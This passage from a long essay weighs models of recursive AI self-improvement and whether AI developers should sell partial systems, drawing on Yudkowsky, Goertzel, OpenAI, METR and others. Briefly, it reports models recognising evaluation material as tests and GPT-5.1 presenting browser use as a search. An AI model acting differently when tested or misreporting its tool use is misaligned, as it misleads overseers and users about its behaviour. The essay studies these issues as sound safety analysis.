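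Their own model uses more cautious assumptions than the table. It holds the computing power for experiments fixed and gives it half the weight in research, so in their median case each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. It also makes r fall steadily as software approaches its limits, which they put between a million and ten million billion times better than the starting point. They estimated about a 60% chance that the feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

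### How large is r?

Nobody has observed r for fully automated research, because nobody has fully automated it. Davidson and Houlden began with a measurement by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, and adjusted it step by step:

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
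| More able models | Efficient training also makes models more capable, which is worth about as much again | 2.8 |
| Work after the main training | Further training, prompting and scaffolds add their own gains | 4 |
| No extra computing power for experiments | Researchers can't run more tests each year, as they do now | 3 |
| No larger machines | Nobody can pick the easy improvements that each new size of machine has offered | 1.7 |
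| Harder ideas by 2030 | Returns fall as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are much larger than the gap between the final figure and 1, and several are little more than informed guesses. Leaving out the third row alone would lower the final figure to roughly 0.8.

A model like this also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separated efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI already handles, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit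 progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli showed that a self-sustaining acceleration needs the returns on both efficiency and capability to be above 1.

His estimates were 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from these ranges, the acceleration happened in 49% of cases. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined.

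Two quite different methods give estimates of the decisive number just above 1, with ranges that extend well below and well above 1. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both rely on Epoch AI's earlier measurements of algorithmic progress. Whether a small self-improving system would advance quickly still seems to be an open question.

### Does computing power hold it back?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Automated researchers can keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by choosing better ones. Otherwise, they will have to wait for results.

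In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution from how far the companies shifted from people to chips in response. An elasticity above 1 means the two can stand in for each other, while an elasticity of 0 means extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

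Whitfill and Wu's simplest estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power was 2.58, which implies that labor could easily replace computing power. They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models, which have required more computing power as the models have grown. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the true value is 0, a software-only explosion would require improvements to become proportionally easier to find as software improves, even without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu thought this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

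Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 27 data points, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that spending on research computing was always a third of spending on training. A different constant fraction would not affect the estimates, but a fraction that changed over the decade could make both wrong.

The size of the machine may also matter because many of the best ideas in AI apparently help only when there is a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses measurements by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of how much better algorithms have increased the efficiency of AI training. The gain was about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest. Over five years, that would come to roughly eightfold for small models and nearly a hundredfold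 for the largest.

To show where this could lead, Cunningham and colleagues used a deliberately extreme model in which ability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing unless T increases. Ability cannot exceed T², so a project with a tenth of the computing power has a ceiling one hundredth as high.

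Davidson and Houlden took a middle position on how easily thinking and chips can substitute for each other. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers and leaves out training and experiments, so his 49% figure would have to come down if computing power for either is scarce.

### What AI companies saw in 2026

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a simple measure of progress called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Tadepalli, the leading models' horizons on METR's software and research tasks have doubled every four to seven months.

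*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early that year, gave a higher estimate of the recent pace, about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

A program can check the answers to METR's tasks, which is not true of most research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He reported that OpenAI's internal horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. He concluded that the gap between forecasts and practice was widening.

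Tests of how well AI can do AI research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. That weakness matters for a seed AI, which would have to find out why its own changes had failed. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that benchmark questions differ from the real problems of training a model.

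The strongest evidence of a working feedback loop comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on November 5. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. People still controlled the process and mostly used AI as a research assistant.

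*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

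Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout, though no faster than before, so a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining. A self-sustaining pace would have to continue with chips and staff held constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raises research effort by at least 15%.

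Cunningham and colleagues then checked this against experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to detect. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. They concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

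The November figures may change that. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model. That doubling is a gain of 15% per point if the newer model is five points better, and more if the gap is smaller. But these figures are the staff's own impressions, collected in informal polls. Total research effort also rises by less than each engineer's productivity, because research needs chips as well as people.

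### What a small project would lack

In 2013 Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion might begin with a system well short of an expert computer scientist. AI has since passed much of the range he had in mind, at least on optimisation problems. So far this has let one company improve its models about twice as fast as before, which is closer to his k slightly above 1 than to a hard takeoff. The lower part of his range now looks too low, at least for systems of this kind.

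All of this evidence comes from very large projects, and the growth model shows why size matters. Suppose a small project had software as good as a leading company's, and AI that could do all the research, but only a thousandth of the computing power. With λ = 0.6, its research would be 1,000^0.6, or about 63, times slower. The first doubling would take about two years instead of eleven days, and the full series of doublings would take about 29 years instead of less than six months. Both would accelerate, since both have an r of 1.2, but the large company would finish the whole series before the small project completed its first doubling. In practice the small project would also start with worse software and do worse at the research.

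Small systems can still advance quickly for a while, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. But if a process has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half, however good the AI becomes at that stage. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably faces a similar limit because its model is frozen, and so would a small team that built a self-improving agent on a very capable rented model.

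The best argument for a small seed AI comes from the human brain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^28 calculations, and they cite an estimate of 10^24 for a lifetime of human learning. If those figures are roughly right, a way of learning exists that needs ten thousand times less computation than the one AI companies are likely to use. A small group that found it and kept it secret might not need a giant data centre, which is close to how Yudkowsky imagined one project pulling ahead.

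The large companies are looking for the same thing, with more researchers and more experiments. The comparison also makes the brain look better than it is, because a child starts with a design that natural selection found by testing something like 10^30 organisms. A small project would have to find some substitute for that search.

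## Why sell the parts before the whole exists?

A small project that lacks computers, programmers and money can try to give other people a reason to supply them. Yudkowsky worked out an early, detailed plan for this in *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence smarter than any human. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that someone would otherwise destroy humanity with nanotechnology. He doubted that a private team could work that fast, because it would spend everything it had on writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. He therefore proposed starting an industry that would do most of the work.

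### Programming tools first

The plan centred on Aicore, a reusable architecture for AI programs. It would be open source, so anyone could use it for free, read its code and contribute improvements. A company that wanted software to analyse its cash flow would write only a module describing how cash flow behaves. Aicore would supply the general abilities, such as planning toward goals, finding causes and making predictions. Yudkowsky compared it to the shared protocols under the World Wide Web, where people other than the protocols' designers had written nearly all the content.

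Yudkowsky named the first stage Chrystalyn. It would be a seed AI without the self-altering parts, so it could not rewrite its own architecture, learn new subjects by itself or adjust when programmers changed its design. It would still have goals, some ability to analyse cause and effect, and at least as much ability to improve itself as Eurisko. Leaving out the self-altering parts would make the job much easier, because programmers could type in knowledge the program could not learn and include parts it could not understand. Later versions would remove these shortcuts. He wanted the design to end up close enough to a seed AI that the team building the real one could use whatever the industry had invented.

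Yudkowsky proposed a programming language called Flare alongside Aicore. A Flare program's code, data and running state would all use the same format, XML, which labels each piece of a text and makes it easy to add more labels. A programmer or an AI could therefore attach notes to any part of a program, and an AI could read and rewrite the program in the same format. Chrystalyn did not need Flare, since Yudkowsky could write it in the existing language Python. He still wanted to spend the first money on Flare because it was easier to build and explain, and an early success would bring the project contacts and credibility.

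He had several reasons for beginning with tools for programmers. A program that understands source code is partway to understanding its own code. Companies would have a profit motive to adopt such tools and improve the AI inside them, since by his figure information technology took up half of all capital spending in the United States. He also thought the software business needed help, because its large projects kept bogging down.

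Yudkowsky cared about the software business partly because he needed hardware. In a June 1999 post, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, he worried that ordinary software no longer needed faster processors (Yudkowsky, 1999). If people stopped buying them, chipmakers could not pay for their increasingly expensive factories, which also made the chips for supercomputers. He wanted word processors and accounting programs that gave better results, as well as faster ones, on a better machine. Something similar happened later with video games, when chips that companies had designed for games became the usual hardware for training neural networks.

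The step between these tools and a seed AI was a self-optimising compiler. Once enough programmers had taught Aicore to read Flare, it could translate any program, including its own, into Flare and then back into fast machine code. Yudkowsky thought the result would be very well optimised but not creative, so a dedicated project would still have to build the seed AI. By then, even a small advance in that project would be worth money to the whole industry, so investors would have a reason to fund it.

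Most of the profit before that point would go to other companies. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he proposed to coordinate the work, to live on donations, eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires. He wanted commerce to supply labour, testing and cheap hardware more than cash. But he worried that AIs sharing their improvements with one another might find all the easy ones in two days, leaving nobody a reason to take part. He also thought AI running throughout the world's software could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", so he saw no need to hurry that stage.

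After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that reversed much of the plan. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not intend to use open-source development, and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He gave no safety reason in the note. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out harder than he expected. The amount of computing power AI companies now use suggests that it did, at least for any method found so far.

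At first the Institute pursued Flare, launching it as a project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001). But the Flare team thought the Institute would probably start writing its AI before a production-quality version existed, and the team seems never to have delivered a working language.

### Webmind and its successor

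Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, tried this approach at Webmind, a company that aimed to build a program of human-level intelligence called the AI Engine. He and five co-founders raised their first money in early 1998. Webmind planned to release increasingly intelligent versions of the engine and to sell products for websites and company networks along the way. The first money would last about three months. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recalled that the founders meant to support themselves by using pieces of the unfinished engine to predict the financial markets.

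The market predictor did well in tests, but hardly anyone would buy it, because investors had met too many frauds and clever people fooling themselves. Webmind moved on to software that sorted documents into categories. Goertzel put its accuracy at 98%, against 40 to 60% for rival products, but the software found only a few customers. The company grew to 130 people. At the start of 2001 the complete engine ran for the first time, hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. Investors backed out, one of them after eight months of negotiation, and the company closed on 2 April 2001, before the mid-2002 date it had scheduled for the engine.

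Selling parts helps a research project most when the product work overlaps with the research, and at Webmind it mostly didn't. The engine was too slow to put inside a product, so the engineers built the market predictor and the document sorter as simpler programs from pieces of its code. But they found that the engine could work out in advance how words and concepts were related, and a lighter product could then use the resulting rules.

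Goertzel thought the conflict had a more basic cause than slow software. A business needs every action to contribute to profit, while researchers have to run into dead ends and back out of them. He wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as makers of new chips sometimes could. This is one founder's view of a company that failed during a crash, along with many others, so it's weak evidence against the approach in general.

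Twelve weeks later, in *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) asked members of a mailing list to invest in a company that would sell software for analysing gene and protein data. He wanted $1 million in all, starting with $100,000 to pay six engineers in Brazil for six months, and he forecast revenue of $20 million to $80 million or more for 2003. He argued that, unless someone funded AGI research directly, the best path was to sell technology from the AGI design in one market and spend the profit on more ambitious research. His early enquiries suggested that a company like this would be much easier to fund than pure research. He admitted that much of the work of building and marketing the products would bring AGI no closer.

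Goertzel also disagreed with Yudkowsky about where an AI should start. Yudkowsky regarded code as an AI's native environment. Goertzel thought it a very poor place for a "baby AI" to start, because code is largely processes rather than data. He thought biology offered plenty of varied data that a program could study without human common sense. Code has turned out to be an excellent market for AI because neural networks can learn from the enormous amount of code people have already written, a reason neither of them gave.

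The biology venture survived as Biomind, which licensed its software to two American health agencies, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. It is less clear whether it ever paid for much AGI research. Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the first money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, came in 2008 from the Singularity Institute and Novamente, another of his companies. Other founders kept trying the same approach. *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, a forum comment from around that time, describes the pattern as earning money from a narrow application first, and cites DeepMind's work on social games and Vicarious's work on computer vision as examples.

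### OpenAI's licence to Microsoft

OpenAI made the same decision despite starting with much more money. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a $1 billion endowment, but by 2019 it had concluded that this was not enough. According to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), computing for an AI that played the video game Dota 2 probably cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Many of its corporate rivals were part of companies with large cloud businesses, so they did not have to pay market rates for computing. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment in 2018.

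On 22 July 2019 OpenAI, which had recently added a for-profit arm, announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI said that its series of increasingly powerful systems needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that the most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Microsoft could then turn the technology into products while OpenAI continued its research, whereas Webmind had tried to do both at once.

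Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would refuse any licence contrary to its mission. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft might get some of its cash back as payment for cloud services.

OpenAI had its first product in under eleven months. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported its release on 11 June 2020. The product was an API, which lets other companies' programs send text to a model that stays on OpenAI's computers. In September, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3, the model behind the API, to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

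In 2019, OpenAI justified the licence by the cost of research. When it launched the API, it added that working with customers would show what problems arise when people use AI in the real world, which would help it deploy later systems safely. It later described its whole approach to releasing language models as "continuous iteration". OpenAI made the safety argument after it had decided to sell, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

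### Money for computing power

The simplest argument is cost. The growth model described earlier supports it, since a project with far less computing power falls behind even if its software is equally good. OpenAI had far more donated money than most nonprofits ever receive and still judged that it couldn't keep up.

OpenAI itself gave the best reply in 2019, when it said that a product changes a developer's focus. How much this matters depends on the product. Webmind's document sorter did little to help its engineers finish the AI Engine, but a developer's own staff use a code-writing model to build the next model. Improving it for customers therefore speeds up research too, much as Yudkowsky planned in 1999. For companies that sell such models, having a product probably distracts from research far less than it once did.

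The money from sales buys faster progress, which improves safety only if the company making the progress is more careful than whichever one would otherwise lead. In 1999, Yudkowsky had a reason to hurry regardless, because he thought nanotechnology might kill everyone if AI came too late. A company that doesn't believe in such a deadline needs some other reason. The argument for selling the parts also fails if a seed AI turns out to be cheap to build, which is why Yudkowsky dropped it in 2000.

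### Learning from real use

Goertzel argued in a 2010 post that people will learn how to make AGI safe only by building limited versions of it. He was replying to the claim, which he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who advances toward AGI without a provably harmless design will very likely end the human race. He doubted that such a proof was possible, because people's notion of safety is too vague and changeable to put into mathematics, and any proof about a physical computer depends on physics that scientists may revise. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

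Goertzel proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, game characters and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from these experiments. People could then decide, with far better knowledge, whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

Selling the parts early is safe only if the early systems can't suddenly improve themselves beyond anyone's control. Goertzel thought such a "hard takeoff" very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual. He worried more that malicious people would get hold of the early systems. Events so far fit his expectation of gradual progress, since AI now beats skilled people at some research tasks and no hard takeoff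 has followed.

A harder objection is that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, just as the early readings from Fermi's reactor gave no warning of what came next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* assumes that such lessons do apply. It describes the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

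OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives some evidence about how well that works. Researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's replies, and have the new model write its own. They count how often the new replies show any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After the release, they compare these estimates with what the model does for real users. They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

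The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be estimated at about 15 or about 7. The worst estimates were wrong by a factor of around ten. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did worse on the behaviours whose frequency changed most from one model to the next.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that models can generally recognise conventional tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the conventional test material as a test, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The simulation would also have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

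OpenAI profits from releasing models, so it has a motive to find that release is informative. But it registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, and the results are fairly good evidence that developers learn things from real conversations that they don't learn from tests. The results also support the assumption behind gradual release, at least for small steps between models, because the prediction method works only if people talk to one model much as they talked to the last. The steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were small, and OpenAI warns that people may use a more capable model differently.

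The method also misses rare failures. The researchers don't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A product that handled a hundred million conversations would produce about ten such failures. Its makers would learn about a problem that the sample would probably have missed, provided that somebody noticed the failures and they did little harm.

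A developer can get much of the rest without selling anything. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An organisation with no customers could use the same data, though such collections exist only because someone let the public use a chatbot.

OpenAI also predicted how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company, using 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with GPT-5.4. Such sessions are closer than customers' chats to the work a self-improving AI would do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures in a long-running model that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access once it had better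 safeguards. The company presents this as support for gradual deployment, which it is, but customers were not involved.

To learn how hostile strangers will use a model, a company has to give strangers access to it, or at least hire people to imitate them, because its own employees can't show this.

### Time for society to adapt

People outside the company may also need time to adjust. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people, policymakers and institutions see what AI systems do, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI wants to avoid a situation in which society has only "one shot to get it right".

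In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, then released it in stages. It said the stages would give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects. It published the full model after it saw no significant misuse. GPT-2 was not a commercial product, so a developer can give people some of that time without selling anything.

OpenAI has since described the episode differently. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives GPT-2 as an example of a system that OpenAI treated with "outsized caution", which it says made sense when it expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a slightly different version of the passage, which uses the word "disproportionate". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting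 the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". Brundage seems to be right, because the company's submission to the government describes a gradual release of the kind it now recommends.

The argument is weakest for self-improving AI, because people can adapt only if the gaps between systems are long enough. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI itself expects that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, even after a slow start. It adds that the dangers of release might at some point outweigh the benefits, in which case it would change its plans significantly, but it sets no threshold. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests the gaps may already be getting shorter.

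The public also sees only what companies release. OpenAI's employees, for example, were using the long-running model before anyone outside the company could try it. But if a developer kept everything in-house until it had finished a seed AI, people would get no practice, which is clearly worse for helping them adapt.

### Talent and influence over norms

Yudkowsky expected popular tools to bring in people as well as money. He hoped that by the time the seed AI project began, a huge pool of programmers would already know how to write code for Aicore. Webmind's experience only partly fits this. Its staff joined to build a thinking machine, and after the company collapsed, a few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the engine without pay. But the products needed different people, and Goertzel later decided that he should have hired visionary marketers even if it meant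 losing a few of his best engineers.

Revenue helps a company pay researchers as expensive as Sutskever, but it also fills the company with people whose job is to sell. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem in his open-source projects. He wanted their leaders to share the goal of building a seed AI so they would keep the work on course, but he thought favouring believers over other contributors would split the community.

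A developer whose technology is popular may also influence how others behave. Yudkowsky planned to do this through Aicore's design. Later versions would contain a goal system with nearly all the precautions he wanted in a real seed AI, so companies that built on Aicore would get those precautions too. OpenAI has relied more on example and argument. *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls for independent audits before release, public standards for when to stop training a model, and an agreement among the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power. OpenAI's simulation method is a modest practical example. Other developers can copy it, and the WildChat result shows that outside auditors can use a version of it without private data.

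A company has this kind of influence partly because it is at the frontier, which takes money, so the argument from influence depends on the argument from cost. The first argument also depends on the company following the norms it sets. OpenAI set a norm with GPT-2 and later cited it as an example of too much caution.

Goertzel made a more general version of the argument in his 2010 post. He wrote that nobody was going to halt progress voluntarily, so people should develop AGI carefully and openly and learn as they went. But any developer can claim to be doing this, and an outsider who hears the claim from several competitors cannot tell which of them will actually be careful.

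## Why could selling the parts be dangerous?

A company that sells part of an AI spreads working technology and earns money, and either can bring a self-improving system closer before anyone knows how to make one safe. Yudkowsky had once wanted a whole industry to build such parts, but by the end of 2004 he was attacking a similar plan on SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human AI.

### The exchange of December 2004

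Justin Corwin, who worked at the AI company A2I2, wrote an essay on the economic value of AI. Investors kept asking what AI was good for, and he wanted a cautious and honest answer.

Corwin expected AI to advance through plateaus, starting at the level of simple animals. Progress would be slow at first and would yield few products. Later, the main difficulty would be training AIs and transferring what one AI had learned to another, and companies could then make an ordinary profit. AI would handle decisions that were too general or too expensive to program but too simple to need a person, and it would gradually take over work from both conventional programs and people. Many businesses use AI in much this way in 2026.

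Corwin acknowledged how much he was assuming. AI had to affect the economy before it changed everything else, and its abilities had to hold steady long enough for people to price them. Its developers also had to keep control of it, although governments might step in, several groups might succeed at once, and spies or pirates might copy the software. Corwin had no evidence about how long the profitable period would last, and he set safety aside as unhelpful for this kind of planning.

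Yudkowsky replied on 29 December, objecting mainly that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. If AI improves only as fast as people build faster computers, he wrote, there can be a "nice little decade when AI makes money". If an AI reaches a threshold somewhere below human ability and then rapidly improves itself, that decade never happens. Ordinary business success could push the AI over the threshold, for example if it earned a billion dollars and the directors spent the money on a supercomputer for it.

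Yudkowsky himself described plateaus in 2002, but he plotted ability against hardware, knowledge and efficiency, not time. A self-improving AI adds to its own knowledge and efficiency, so it might very quickly cross a plateau that looks long on that graph.

Corwin had called the developers' hold on their technology "tenuous". Yudkowsky thought this a strange word for the uncontrolled spread of something that could wipe out the world. He did not intend to build an AI that thieves could easily use. He argued that an AI made for a single purpose would be hard to repurpose, just as someone who stole the manuscript of *The Lord of the Rings* could not change its hero without rewriting the book. He admitted that people who stole the AI might still destroy the world.

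Yudkowsky also worried that researchers who spend years answering investors' questions about whether AI can make money would come to think about that instead of whether humanity survives. He gave himself as an example. People had told him throughout his youth that intelligence had nothing to do with morality, and arguing against them had helped lead him to the opposite mistake of believing that any superintelligence would be benevolent.

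Corwin had written that AI would "most likely" redefine human activity, and Yudkowsky accused him of planning as if it wouldn't. Yudkowsky thought that people who want to sound reasonable count the same doubt several times. In a simplified version of his example, you are 70% sure that a coin has heads on both sides. The chance of three heads in a row is then at least 70%. Someone who counts the original doubt again at each flip multiplies 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 and gets 34%.

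Corwin doubted that the Singularity Institute could build AI with a few people and no money. Yudkowsky answered that the weakness of one plan does not make another safe, and that anyone who thinks building AI takes many people should work out how to do it safely with many people.

### Is there time to make a profit?

The profitable years Corwin described did arrive. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*. Either the threshold is higher than Yudkowsky feared or neural networks don't have one.

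By 2008 he had a version of the argument that did not need a low threshold. He wrote that an AI's progress would probably be either too slow to matter or far too fast for people, with only a narrow "keyhole" between the two. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, compared this to the "hockey stick" forecasts in dotcom business plans, which stay flat for a while and then shoot upward. The evidence so far favours Hanson. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up at Anthropic of somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times, which is quick but slow enough for people to notice and debate.

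How long the profitable years will last is much less certain. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor with no human help. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If AI reaches that point by the end of 2028, people will have been buying coding agents for less than four years. In October, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI that they expected full RSI in 3 to 12 months, or sooner, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT.

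These forecasts come from people whose employers benefit from excitement about AI, but who also have the best view of the work. A company can't safely assume it will have a decade to spend today's profits on careful research. Yudkowsky's argument about the threshold still holds in that limited form.

### Sales that pay for the next system

Companies buy computing power continuously, partly with borrowed money, whereas Yudkowsky imagined the directors making one large purchase. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that Anthropic had a new $63 billion debt deal to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lenders would be unlikely to offer that much to a company without customers.

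A startup founder made a similar point in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The founder said that AI labs have to raise roughly another $20 billion every year, and that showing revenue growth is a key part of persuading investors.

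AI-assisted research is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, values its researchers' use of AI agents at the prices a customer would pay. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, or nearly $900,000 a year. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, or more than $8 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but at list prices the $1 million that Goertzel asked for in 2001 would pay for only about 14 months of the median researcher's use.

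The evidence on Yudkowsky's supercomputer is mixed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was more capable than expected from the company's earlier trend, and iXBT reports that the company credits greater investment and more computing power and says AI did not contribute significantly. Spending more can therefore produce a more capable system even when the self-improvement loop is weak.

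Coding agents strengthen the argument because the same product earns money and helps build its successor. Mint reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, though the company says this probably overstates the gain. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* notes that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself.

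Revenue can pay for safety work too. Between January and September, OpenAI's recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area there. Some of this growth followed a July security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The figure counts weeks of work, not results, so it can't show whether safety is keeping up with the systems the same revenue pays for.

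### Tools that speed up rivals

A company that buys a coding agent can use it to write accounting software or to train a competing AI, and the seller can't easily tell which. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists jobs in AI development that agents already speed up, including machine-learning engineering, work on the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips, the search for new algorithms, and the design of scaffolds for other agents. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 12 of whom suggested that releasing such systems could help competitors.

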